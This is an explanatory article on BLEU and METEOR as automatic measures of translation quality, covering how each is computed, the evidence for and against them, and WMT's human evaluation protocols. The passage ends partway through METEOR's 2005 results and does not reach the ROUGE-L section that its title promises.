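# BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L as Measures of LLM Translation Quality

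## How a translation is scored against a human reference

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L are automatic scores for the quality of a machine translation. Each compares the machine translation with a human translation of the same text, and the score is higher when the two share more words and word sequences. BLEU counts matching runs of words. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word. ROUGE-L, originally a measure for summaries, is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. None of them uses the original text. Researchers have used such scores to compare translation systems for more than two decades, and now apply them to large language models (LLMs), general-purpose programs for which translation is one task among many.

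BLEU, developed at IBM and published in 2002, was the first of the three metrics. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote in *BLEU* that human evaluations could take weeks or months and used labour that could not be reused, while developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes helped. They proposed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", as a substitute for human judges when checks have to be quick or frequent. It is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, so scoring requires only a collection of good human translations and a numerical measure of closeness.

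Scoring a translation against a human reference assumes that the closer the two are, the better the translation is. But most sentences have many good translations, and a machine may find one that the human translator did not. The human translation is also not always the best available. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where teams translate the same texts and people rate the results, the professional translation reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs.

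Human judgement is also still slow and expensive. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36 teams submitted systems and that the organisers could not afford to have people judge them all, so they used automatic metrics to choose which systems went on to human raters. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) timed professional translators rating English-to-Japanese output, who took an average of 77.8 seconds per paragraph-sized passage. At that pace, rating ten translations of each of their 97 passages once takes about 21 hours for a single language pair, while a computer calculates BLEU for the same material in seconds.

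### The words and what they count

A translator renders the German sentence "Die Katze schlief auf dem Sofa" as "The cat slept on the sofa", and this human version is the reference. A machine produces "The cat was sleeping on the couch", which is the candidate. The sentence is one segment, the unit of text that receives a score. WMT's test sets used single sentences as segments up to 2024, and its newer ones use longer units of several sentences (WMT, 2026). In 2025 the organisers aimed for about 100 words per segment.

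An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a single word is a 1-gram, or unigram. The reference above contains five 2-grams ("the cat", "cat slept", "slept on", "on the", "the sofa"). The candidate contains six, of which two, "the cat" and "on the", also occur in the reference.

Precision is the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference. Four of the candidate's seven words do ("the", "cat", "on", "the"), so its precision is 4/7, or 0.57. Recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate, which here is 4/6, or 0.67. The two can differ widely. A candidate containing only "The cat" would have a precision of 2/2, because both words occur in the reference, but a recall of 2/6, because the other four words of the reference are missing.

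All these counts depend on tokenisation, the rule that cuts a text into the units to be counted. Suppose both sentences end with a full stop. A rule that cuts only at spaces leaves "sofa." and "couch." as two different words, and precision stays at 4/7. A rule that splits off punctuation makes the full stop a separate word, which matches, so precision rises to 5/8, or 0.63, for the same translation. The problem is worse in languages such as Japanese, which puts no spaces between words. Kocmi and colleagues measured their Japanese test texts in characters for this reason. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the organisers of WMT's companion contest for metrics switched to a separate tokeniser for each language for BLEU scores on translations into Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

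A score depends partly on how the reference was produced. In 2025 professional translators wrote WMT's references from scratch. For 2026 the organisers moved to machine output that people had corrected, or that an automatic procedure had selected and reviewed, and for some languages they planned no reference at all. A candidate may score higher against a corrected machine translation partly because machine translations resemble one another.

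### Other metrics, and two kinds of translator

BLEU and related metrics are overlap metrics, which count the material a translation shares with the reference and contain no model trained on human ratings of quality. Two others, chrF and spBLEU, also appear often in the literature. chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words, so "slept" and "sleeping" get partial credit for sharing the letters "sle". spBLEU is BLEU computed on word fragments, using the same fixed tokeniser for every language.

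Trained metrics are neural networks that learn to predict human ratings. COMET does this from numerical representations of the source, the candidate and the reference, and its 2022 version, COMET-22, is still a standard baseline. MetricX is an existing language model (Google's Gemma 3 in the 2025 version) trained further on human ratings from past WMT rounds. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted to rate a translation. Lavie and colleagues tested twelve LLM judges with a single prompt template, without special training or worked examples.

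The systems that produce candidate translations have also changed. A dedicated translation system learns from large numbers of sentence pairs and only translates. It usually has an encoder-decoder design, as Meta's NLLB does, in which one half of the network reads the source and the other half writes the translation. A general-purpose LLM has only the writing half, learns mostly from ordinary text, and translates when a user prompts it to. LLMs now dominate the field. All but one of the outside entries to WMT's 2025 translation task used one, usually after further training on translation.

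LLMs can translate a whole document at once, though not reliably. When Kocmi and colleagues asked models to translate entire documents and keep the paragraph breaks, GPT-4.1 did so for 97.1% of the material and the small Llama 3.1 8B for only 27.1%; the rest had to be translated paragraph by paragraph. LLMs can also follow instructions about formality, terminology or file format, and WMT (2026) announced that it would count a failure to follow them as a translation error. But LLMs also make errors that older systems seldom made, such as adding commentary around the translation or writing in the wrong language. Overlap metrics reflect all of this only through whether words match the reference.

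### How people judge translations

Every metric is judged against human ratings, so it matters how raters arrive at them. Papineni and colleagues asked 20 people, none of them professional translators, to rate sentences from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). WMT uses more elaborate protocols.

Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), expert annotators mark each error in the translation, give it a category such as fluency or punctuation, and class it as minor or major. A formula then computes the score from these errors, rather than from the annotators' overall opinion, generally by subtracting 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. A paragraph with two clumsy phrasings and one serious mistranslation therefore scores −7.

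ESA (Error Span Annotation) drops MQM's error categories and adds an overall rating. Annotators mark each error as minor or major, then rate the translation on a slider from 0 to 100, with guide points at 0 ("broken"), 33 ("flawed"), 66 ("good") and 100 ("perfect"). Marking the errors first is meant to anchor the rating. According to *Error Span Annotation* (2024), ESA was 32% faster than MQM, annotators agreed better with each other and with their own earlier ratings, and they needed no training in MQM's categories. Scores computed from the marked errors alone did worse than the full procedure, which supports keeping the slider. In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 human-rated language pairs and MQM for the other two.

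Even careful raters disagree about translation quality. In the main experiment of Zouhar and colleagues, two annotators who scored the same translation on its own differed by an average of 20 points out of 100. When annotators saw three systems' translations side by side (contrastive ESA), the gap fell to 17 points and the time per passage fell to 53.7 seconds, but annotators were no more consistent with their own earlier scores. WMT adopted the side-by-side method for 2026. Because human ratings vary this much, a metric should not be expected to match one annotator's rating more closely than a second annotator would.

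### How a metric is tested

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same translations. They do this at system level, comparing translation systems by their overall scores, and at segment level, comparing individual translations of the same segment. In the invented example below, three systems, A, B and C, each translate four segments. Each cell gives the human rating first and the metric's score second.

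| System | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 30 | 80 / 50 | 95 / 40 | 75 / 60 | 85 / 45 |
| B | 80 / 40 | 90 / 35 | 70 / 35 | 60 / 30 | 75 / 35 |
| C | 60 / 20 | 50 / 40 | 80 / 30 | 50 / 10 | 60 / 25 |

The metric's scores are far lower than the human ones, but this doesn't matter because only the relation between them counts. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of averages fit a straight line. A perfect fit is 1, and here the correlation is 0.99. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as the human raters. At system level, the metric ranks all three pairs correctly (A above B, A above C, B above C).

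At segment level, the translations form twelve pairs, three for each segment. The metric orders eight of them as the human ratings do, while random guessing would get about six right. Its four errors are ranking B above A in segment 1, both A and C above B in segment 2, and B above C in segment 3. WMT likewise compares only translations of the same source segment, because comparing an easy sentence with a hard one would mix the difficulty of the text with the quality of the translation.

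In the paper that introduced BLEU, Papineni and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of English speakers who judged readability, and 0.96 with those of Chinese speakers who could also read the source. But they compared only five translators, three machines and two humans, and the human translations scored at least twice as high on BLEU as any machine's. Two well-separated clusters like these can easily produce a high correlation. BLEU also ranked the three machines in the same order as the judges did, which is stronger evidence, although two of the machines were close.

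Pairwise accuracy has the opposite fault of ignoring size: a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one. Since 2024 WMT has therefore used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) at system level. For each pair of systems it computes a p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores. The p-value here runs from near 0, when A is clearly ahead of B, through 0.5, when they are level, to near 1, when B is clearly ahead. To obtain it, the organisers swap the two systems' scores at random on some of the segments, 1,000 times over, and count how often chance alone produces a lead as large as the real one. SPA is then the average, over all pairs, of

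1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Suppose that on a longer test A's lead over B is uncertain in the human ratings (p = 0.30) but looks secure in the metric's scores (p = 0.02), and the p-values agree for the other two pairs. SPA is then (0.72 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.91, while plain pairwise accuracy remains 1. A rival metric that scored B just above A (p = 0.55) would get the order wrong but have a slightly higher SPA, 0.92, because its p-value for that pair is closer to the human one.

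Lavie and colleagues found that SPA and plain accuracy ranked the metrics almost identically in 2025, though SPA sorted them into 20 statistically distinct groups and plain accuracy into 10. SPA has a minor technical flaw when applied to BLEU. It averages segment scores to save computing time, whereas a proper BLEU score pools counts across the whole test set.

A metric can be reliable for whole systems but unreliable for single sentences because many of its errors come from chance differences in wording. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" where every reference has "economy of East Asia". The phrase is fluent and correct, but it loses heavily because it shares no 2-gram with the references. Another system will lose points the same way on other phrases, so the losses even out over hundreds of sentences.

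BLEU needs many sentences to compare translation systems reliably. The BLEU paper split a 500-sentence test set into 20 blocks of 25 and scored each block separately. The two closest machine systems averaged 0.081 and 0.090, a statistically significant difference across the 20 blocks. But scores varied so much between blocks that, by a rough calculation, the weaker system would have come out ahead in about one block in five. Scores for single sentences are even less reliable.

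Averaging removes only the errors that affect all systems alike. If a metric favours something that one system does consistently, a longer test makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Some systems generate many candidate translations and keep the one that an automatic metric rates highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its metric-based ranking might be biased towards these systems and that the human ranking would replace it. The organisers decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking for 2026.

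## How BLEU is computed

BLEU is a precision score multiplied by a length penalty. The precision score measures what share of the word sequences in the candidate translations also occur in a reference. The penalty lowers BLEU when the candidates are shorter than the references. Both are calculated over the whole test set. The result lies between 0 and 1, but SacreBLEU, the standard tool today, multiplies it by 100.

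### Clipped precision

Plain precision can give a bad translation a perfect score. Papineni and colleagues imagine a machine that outputs "the the the the the the the" where the references are "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". All seven words occur in a reference, so plain precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore caps the credit for each word at the most times it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in one reference and once in the other, so the cap is two and the clipped precision is 2/7.

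The same rule applies to longer n-grams. Neither reference contains "the the", so the 2-gram precision of this candidate is 0/6.

A more realistic example in the same paper compares two English translations of a Chinese sentence with three references. The good translation is "It is a guide to action which ensures that the military always obeys the ...". The poor one is "It is to insure the troops forever hearing the activity guidebook that party direct". In the good translation, 17 of the 18 words occur in a reference (the exception is "obeys"), as do 10 of its 17 2-grams, 7 of its 16 3-grams and 4 of its 15 4-grams. The poor translation matches 8 of its 14 words, but only one of its 13 2-grams, "it is", and nothing longer. Single words separate the two translations moderately well, but longer sequences do so much better.

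Clipping matters little in practice. In *BLEU Deconstructed*, Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) removed or replaced one component of BLEU at a time and compared the results with human rankings from WMT's 2009 to 2011 campaigns. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of translation pairs that a metric orders as the raters do, minus the share that it orders the other way. A tau of 0.2 means that the metric agrees with the raters on about 60% of pairs. On single sentences, BLEU had a tau of 0.212 with clipping and 0.210 without it. Even without clipping, a system that repeats "the" gets a lower score because it loses longer matches.

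### Adding up a test set

BLEU is calculated over the whole test set, not by averaging sentence scores. For each n-gram length, the program counts the clipped matches in each sentence, adds up these counts, and divides the sum by the total number of n-grams of that length in the candidates. This gives four fractions, from p₁ for single words to p₄ for 4-grams.

*Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score* (Lee, Li and colleagues), a module of the Python language library NLTK, illustrates the difference with a test set of two sentences. One is the good translation about the military, and the other is "he read the book because he was interested in world history", for which the reference has the two halves in the opposite order.

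| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military sentence | 17/18 | 10/17 | 7/16 | 4/15 | 0.505 |
| History sentence | 11/11 | 9/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 0.740 |
| Both, counts added up | 28/29 | 19/27 | 13/25 | 8/23 | 0.592 |

The average of the two sentence scores would be 0.622. The pooled score is lower because the military sentence is longer and contributes more n-grams. In a pooled score every word has about the same weight, so a sentence of 40 words counts roughly four times as much as one of ten.

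### Combining the four precisions

BLEU combines the four precisions with a geometric mean, multiplying them and taking the fourth root. Papineni and colleagues first tried an ordinary weighted average, with encouraging results. But precision falls steeply as n-grams get longer, roughly by a constant factor at each step, so an ordinary average depends most on single-word precision. In the military sentence, halving p₁ would lower an ordinary average by 21%, while halving p₄ would lower it by only 6%. With a geometric mean, halving any of the four lowers the score by 16%.

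BLEU counts n-grams only up to length 4 because that maximum correlated best with the English-speaking judges' scores in the original experiment, although maximums of 3 and 5 gave comparable results.

Giving long n-grams this much influence makes the score less stable, because long matches are rare. If a small test set contains ten matching 4-grams, five more or fewer by chance will move the score considerably. George Doddington of the US standards institute NIST made this criticism in the year BLEU appeared, in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2002). He proposed replacing the geometric mean with an ordinary average and giving more weight to rare n-grams, which carry more information than common ones such as "of the". His variant, known as the NIST score, correlated better than BLEU with ratings of how much meaning a translation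 conveyed on all four of his data sets, but with ratings of fluency on only one. BLEU has kept the geometric mean, although Song and colleagues later found that an ordinary average raised its tau on single sentences from 0.212 to 0.229. On whole test sets, the change made almost no difference.

### Length, and why BLEU leaves out recall

Precision alone can give a high score to a translation that is far too short. Papineni and colleagues give the example of "of the" as a candidate translation of the sentence about the military. Both words and the 2-gram they form occur in a reference, so the candidate's 1-gram and 2-gram precisions are both 1.

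A candidate that is too long needs no extra penalty, because every superfluous word enlarges the denominator of the precision. For candidates that are too short, BLEU has the brevity penalty, BP. Let c be the total length of all candidates in words and r the total length of the references. Then

BP = 1 if c > r

BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

When the candidates are as long as the references, r/c is 1 and the penalty is e⁰, or 1, so the score doesn't change. The penalty is about 0.89 when the candidates are 10% shorter than the references, and about 0.37 when they are half as long. For "of the", where the closest reference has 16 words, it is e^(1 − 16/2), or about 0.0009.

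When a sentence has several references, r uses the reference length closest to the candidate's. If the references have 12, 15 and 17 words and the candidate has 12, there is no penalty. BLEU adds up the lengths over the whole test set before computing BP, so a long translation can offset a short one. Penalizing each sentence separately would be harsh on short sentences, since a four-word translation of a five-word reference would lose 22% of its score for one missing word.

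The complete formula is

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + w₃ ln p₃ + w₄ ln p₄)

where each weight w is 1/4. This is the same as BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4). For the military sentence it gives 1 × (17/18 × 10/17 × 7/16 × 4/15)^(1/4), or 0.505.

Precision is usually paired with recall, which would catch missing words directly. Papineni and colleagues left recall out because they expected several references for each sentence. Suppose three translators write "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls every word in the references, while the better translation "I always do" recalls only some of them. One could identify synonyms in the references and then measure recall of meanings, but Papineni and colleagues thought this too complicated when references also differ in length and word order. A companion paper, *Corpus-based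 Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), describes the brevity penalty as "recall on length".

The argument against using recall is sound when there are several references, but most test sets have only one, which makes recall simple to compute. The brevity penalty is also a weak substitute for recall because it depends only on length. A candidate that drops the main point and adds the same number of irrelevant words is not penalized. Song and colleagues found that recall did better than precision on single sentences. Their best variant, which used only single-word recall and no brevity penalty, had a tau of 0.273, against 0.212 for BLEU. The advantage disappeared on whole test sets, where BLEU's average rank correlation with the human rankings was 0.796 and that of the variant using recall of 1- to 4-grams was 0.793.

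### Synonyms, word forms and fluency

BLEU matches words only when they are identical strings of letters, so "sofa" does not match "couch" and "slept" does not match "sleeping". A synonym or another form of a word earns credit only if it appears in another reference.

The candidate from the previous section, "The cat was sleeping on the couch", shares four of its seven words and two of its six 2-grams with the reference. Adding a second reference, "The cat was asleep on the couch", would raise the matches to six words and four 2-grams, and add two 3-grams, although the candidate and its quality would be the same.

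More references therefore mean higher scores. In the 2002 experiment, a human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found the same effect on a WMT 2017 test set, where one English-to-Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Scores from test sets with different numbers of references are not comparable. A score of 0.26 also doesn't mean that three quarters of the translation is wrong.

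Using several references also creates a problem, because a candidate can collect matches from all of them. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, point out that if one reference has "carry" and another has "take" for the same source word, a candidate that contains both earns credit twice. They also note that the score doesn't depend on what an unmatched word is. "The cat was barking on the roof" scores the same as "The cat was sleeping on the couch" against the original reference. Every word also has equal weight, so leaving out "not" lowers the score no more than leaving out "the".

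BLEU has no model of grammar either. Longer n-grams stand in for one. Papineni and colleagues reasoned that a translation with the right single words probably conveys the meaning, which evaluators call adequacy, while a translation that shares sequences of three or four words with a human text probably reads well, which they call fluency. There is evidence for this. Lin and Och (2004), in *ORANGE*, computed BLEU with different maximum lengths for eight Chinese-to-English systems and compared the scores with human ratings:

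| Longest n-gram | Correlation with adequacy | Correlation with fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

Eight systems is a small sample, and the uncertainty ranges for fluency overlap. But the companion BLEU paper reports the same pattern for translations from French and Spanish.

The longer n-grams measure fluency only in the reference's own phrases, so a grammatical sentence that uses other phrases gains nothing from being grammatical. In the extreme case, according to Papineni (2002) in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, a sentence that shares no words with the references scores 0, however fluent it is.

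### Single sentences and smoothing

A geometric mean is zero if any of the numbers in it is zero. The candidate about the cat shares no 3-gram with its single reference, so p₃ and p₄ are both 0 and the BLEU score is 0, although the translation is correct. Papineni and colleagues knew about this, but they meant BLEU for whole test sets, where having no matching 4-grams should be extremely rare. It is common for single sentences, so a good translation of one sentence can score the same as gibberish.

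Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive values so that the shorter matches still count. Three methods are common. The floor method replaces each count of zero matches with a small constant, usually 0.1. The exponential method, which comes from NIST's scoring program, replaces the first zero with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on. The add-one method, which Lin and Och introduced, adds 1 to both the matches and the total for every n-gram longer than one word. The choice makes a large difference to the cat sentence:

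| Method | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 2/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
| Floor | 2/6 | 0.1/5 | 0.1/4 | 0.10 |
| Exponential | 2/6 | 0.5/5 | 0.25/4 | 0.19 |
| Add-one | 3/7 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 0.30 |

The same sentence can score three times as high with one smoothing method as with another, so a sentence-level BLEU score is hard to interpret unless the method is known. The standard tool, sacrebleu, uses the exponential method by default in *bleu.py*, its code for computing BLEU. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), a study of multilingual translation tests, used this default and needed it even for whole test sets, because some of the "translations" it scored were dummies that only copied names from the source, and many of these were empty.

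Smoothing doesn't help a very short sentence. A three-word translation contains no 4-grams, so it scores 0 with SacreBLEU's default settings even if it is identical to the reference. An option called "effective order" leaves out the n-gram lengths that the translation is too short to contain, and the program displays a warning if a user scores a single sentence without it.

Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, tested seven smoothing methods, three of them new, against human rankings from WMT. Depending on the method, smoothing raised the tau for single sentences from 0.165 to between 0.224 and 0.236 for translations into English, and from 0.119 to between 0.178 and 0.187 for translations out of English. Even at the best tau, 0.236, BLEU put the better of two translations first only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for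 guessing.

On whole test sets all seven methods gave the same BLEU score, since there were no zeros to replace. Chen and Cherry also tried averaging the sentence scores, weighted by reference length, instead of pooling the counts. For translations into English, the average correlated slightly better with human judgements of systems (about 0.76, against 0.72 for standard BLEU). On this evidence, BLEU works because it is computed over many sentences rather than because it pools their counts, though pooling is part of its definition.

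### The experiment of 2002

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on Chinese-to-English translations of about 500 sentences from 40 news stories. They scored three commercial translation programs and two human translators against two professional reference translations. One translator, H1, was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English, and the other, H2, was a native speaker of English.

| System | BLEU |
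|---|---|
| S1 (machine) | 0.0527 |
| S2 (machine) | 0.0829 |
| S3 (machine) | 0.0930 |
| H1 (human) | 0.1934 |
| H2 (human) | 0.2571 |

Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for several years rated all five translations of each of 50 randomly chosen sentences.

The English speakers ranked the five systems in the same order as BLEU. On the five-point scale, they rated S2 0.326 points above S1 and S3 0.114 points above S2, and both differences were statistically significant. They rated H1 far above S3, and H2 somewhat above H1. These ratings gave the correlations of 0.99 (English speakers) and 0.96 (Chinese speakers) reported in the previous section.

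The bilingual judges could not reliably tell the two human translators apart, but BLEU scored H2 0.064 above H1, a larger gap than the one between the worst and best machines (0.040). Papineni and colleagues suggest that the bilingual judges cared more about meaning and the monolingual English speakers more about fluency. If so, BLEU's scores were closer to the judgments of the English speakers, who could not check the translations against the source.

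Tests in other languages gave similar results. Papineni reports correlations of 0.98 for Arabic, 0.94 (adequacy) and 0.99 (fluency) for French, and 0.98 and 0.96 for Spanish. But these tests also mixed human translators with machines. Doddington separated the two, using six commercial programs and seven professional translators of Chinese. BLEU correlated strongly with human ratings among the programs and much less among the professionals. He thought the differences between professionals might be too subtle to show up in n-gram counts. This result is less encouraging for comparing systems that all translate well.

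### The assumption that style cancels out

"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" acknowledges, with its "East Asian economy" example, that BLEU scores many individual sentences unfairly. The paper assumes that this does not affect comparisons between systems, because all systems are scored against the same references, which come from several translators with different styles. A system that loses points because one translator prefers a certain phrase should gain them back when another translator prefers something else.

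They tested part of this assumption. For each of the 40 news stories, they kept one of the four references, chosen at random, so the test set had a single reference per sentence but a mixture of styles. The ranking of the five systems did not change. They concluded that a large test set with one reference per sentence would be enough if the references came from more than one translator.

Doddington scored six commercial translation programs against four different pairs of references. Changing the references raised or lowered all the scores together and left the ranking largely the same. He also found that using more than one reference did not significantly improve the correlation with human judgments.

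Both results come from systems that were either similar to each other or so far apart in quality that style hardly mattered, which is not enough to establish the assumption. It fails if one system consistently phrases things as the references do and another doesn't. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore recommended BLEU for tracking the progress of a single system and for comparing systems built on similar principles, but advised against using it to compare radically different ones. The 2002 experiments predate LLMs, so they cannot show whether the assumption holds for them.

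### How many sentences share a score

Callison-Burch and colleagues also made a more basic objection, that BLEU captures little about word order. BLEU checks whether n-grams match, but not where in the sentence they occur. Cutting a candidate wherever two neighbouring words do not form a matching 2-gram, and then rearranging the pieces, therefore loses no matches. Longer matches survive too, because every matching 3-gram or 4-gram consists of matching 2-grams and so lies inside one piece.

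The five pieces of the cat sentence are "the cat", "was", "sleeping", "on the" and "couch". They can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. One arrangement, "couch on the was the cat sleeping", has the same BLEU score as the original under any smoothing method. In general, a candidate of k words with b matching 2-grams has (k − b)! such arrangements, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

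"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" gives an example from a machine translation evaluation that NIST ran in 2005. The source sentence says that a man named Orejuela appeared calm on his way to the plane that would take him to Miami. The machine's version, "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ...", lacks a subject and a verb. Counting punctuation marks as words, it has 18 words, of which 15 match the reference translations, along with 10 2-grams, 5 3-grams and 3 4-grams. Its BLEU score is about 0.42. Keeping the matched 2-grams intact leaves 18 − 10 = 8 blocks of words, which can be put in 8!, or 40,320, orders that score at least as well, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken".

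Some longer sentences from the same evaluation could be arranged in more than 10⁷³ ways, which corresponds to a sentence in about 55 pieces. A version that also replaces the matching words, using the same number of n-grams from other parts of the references, begins "was being led to the calm as he was would take carry him" and has the same score as the machine's original sentence.

These sentences are artificial, since no translation system shuffles its output at random. But they prove that two translations of very different quality can have the same BLEU score, so a higher score does not guarantee a better translation. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real systems produce such pairs. The paper calls the problem theoretical until it presents real cases, including an evaluation in which the system that people rated best came sixth by BLEU.

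The number of arrangements also falls quickly as a candidate gets closer to a reference. If the sentence about Orejuela had 15 matching 2-grams instead of 10, it would have only 3!, or 6, arrangements. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that the problem shrinks as translations improve. But the formula measures closeness to the reference rather than quality, so an excellent translation that words everything differently breaks into as many pieces as a bad one, and BLEU is equally insensitive to their order.

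## How METEOR matches stems and synonyms

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released METEOR ("Metric for Evaluation of Translation with Explicit ORdering") in 2004 as a response to BLEU. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) criticized BLEU for ignoring recall, giving many single sentences a score of zero, measuring grammar only indirectly, and counting matches without settling which candidate word corresponds to which reference word. METEOR instead pairs individual words, including synonyms and different forms of the same word, and computes a score for each sentence from the pairs.

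### Pairing the words

METEOR first aligns the candidate with the reference by pairing their words one to one. Each word can belong to only one pair, so repeating a word more often than it appears in the reference adds no matches, as with BLEU's clipping. If there are several references, METEOR scores the candidate against each one separately and keeps the highest score. It therefore can't combine a match for "carry" in one reference with a match for "take" in another, as BLEU can.

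METEOR matches words in three stages, each of which considers only words that the earlier stages left unmatched. The first stage matches identical words. The second uses the Porter stemmer, a program that strips English endings by rule, so that "computers" matches "computer". The third uses WordNet, a database that groups English words with a shared meaning into "synsets". Two words match if they have a synset in common. Banerjee and Lavie call this a "poor-man's synonymy detection algorithm" because it does not determine which sense a word has in its sentence.

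In the cat example, the candidate is "The cat was sleeping on the couch" and the reference is "The cat slept on the sofa". The first stage pairs "the", "cat", "on" and the second "the". The second stage adds nothing, because the stemmer cuts "sleeping" to "sleep" but leaves the irregular form "slept" unchanged. The third stage pairs "couch" with "sofa", which share a synset. It also pairs "sleeping" with "slept", leaving only "was" unpaired. Elloumi, Blanchon and colleagues explain in *METEOR for Multiple Target Languages using DBnary* that METEOR finds a word's dictionary form with a WordNet function that includes a list of irregular forms.

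Several alignments often match the same number of words. If the two sentences are written one above the other and a line joins each matched pair, METEOR's choice is the alignment with the fewest crossing lines. In the paper's example, the candidate is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience". Both contain "the" twice. Pairing each "the" with its counterpart in order produces no crossings, while swapping them produces seven.

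### From pairs to a score

METEOR calculates precision (P) and recall (R) from the number of pairs, m, and combines them in a weighted harmonic mean:

Fmean = PR / (0.9P + 0.1R)

It then groups the paired words into chunks. A chunk is a run of paired words that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences, and the program uses as few chunks as possible. The number of chunks determines a fragmentation penalty, which lowers the score:

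Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / m)³

Score = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

In the president example, all six words of the candidate match words in the reference, so P is 6/6 and R is 6/7, which gives an Fmean of 0.870. The matches form two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience", because "then" separates them in the reference. The penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³, or 0.019, and the score is 0.85.

For the cat sentence, the score depends heavily on the third stage:

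| Stages used | Pairs | Precision | Recall | Chunks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4 | 4/7 | 4/6 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Exact, stem | 4 | 4/7 | 4/6 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Exact, stem, synonym | 6 | 6/7 | 6/6 | 2 | 0.97 |

BLEU gave the same sentence between 0 and 0.30, depending on the smoothing method.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, omissions lower the score much more than additions do. A candidate made up of exactly half the reference's words has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an Fmean of 0.53. A candidate that contains the whole reference plus an equal number of superfluous words has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an Fmean of 0.91. This encourages padding, and Lavie and Denkowski (2009), in *The METEOR metric for automatic evaluation of machine translation*, report that a May 2009 release added a length penalty to stop very long candidates with high recall and low precision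 from scoring too well.

To score a whole test set, METEOR adds up the pairs, words and chunks across all sentences and applies the same formulas to the totals, much as BLEU pools its n-gram counts.

### Word order without longer n-grams

The fragmentation penalty serves the same purpose as 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams in BLEU. It is largest, at 0.5, when no two paired words are neighbours in both sentences. Because of the cube, it drops quickly as the chunks get longer, to 0.06 when they average two words and 0.02 when they average three.

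METEOR scores word order separately from word choice, while BLEU mixes the two. If a 20-word candidate differs from its reference in one word in the middle, one unigram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams fail to match, and BLEU falls to 0.86. In METEOR, the same difference removes one matched pair and splits one chunk into two, giving a score of 0.95. A synonym doesn't break a chunk, so "sleeping on the couch" forms a single chunk with "slept on the sofa".

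METEOR can also tell apart some sentences that BLEU can't. The scrambled version "couch on the was the cat sleeping" has the same BLEU score as the original candidate. Its METEOR precision and recall are also the same, but it has five chunks instead of two, so it scores 0.70 instead of 0.97.

The penalty is a narrow measure of fluency because it checks only whether the paired words follow the reference's order. It lowers the score of a fluent sentence that puts its clauses in a different order, but may miss grammatical errors. For example, "The president speak to the audience" scores 0.85, the same as the correct version, because "speak" and "spoke" have the same dictionary form and the word order is unchanged.

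### The experiments of 2005

Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on English translations of 664 Arabic and 920 Chinese sentences from a 2003 evaluation, with four references per sentence. Six systems had translated the Arabic sentences and seven had translated the Chinese ones. Two judges had rated each translation from 1 to 5 for adequacy and again for fluency, and the experiment used the average of all four ratings.

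At system level, the paper reports results only for the Chinese data. At segment level, it leaves out BLEU and NIST because their designers meant them for whole test sets, and Banerjee and Lavie considered a segment-level comparison unfair.

| Score | Chinese, system level | Arabic, segment level | Chinese, segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.817 | | |
| NIST | 0.892 | | |
| Precision | 0.752 | 0.287 | 0.286 |
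| Recall | 0.941 | 0.334 | 0.320 |
| Fmean | 0.952 | 0.340 | 0.327 |
| METEOR | 0.964 | 0.347 | 0.331 |

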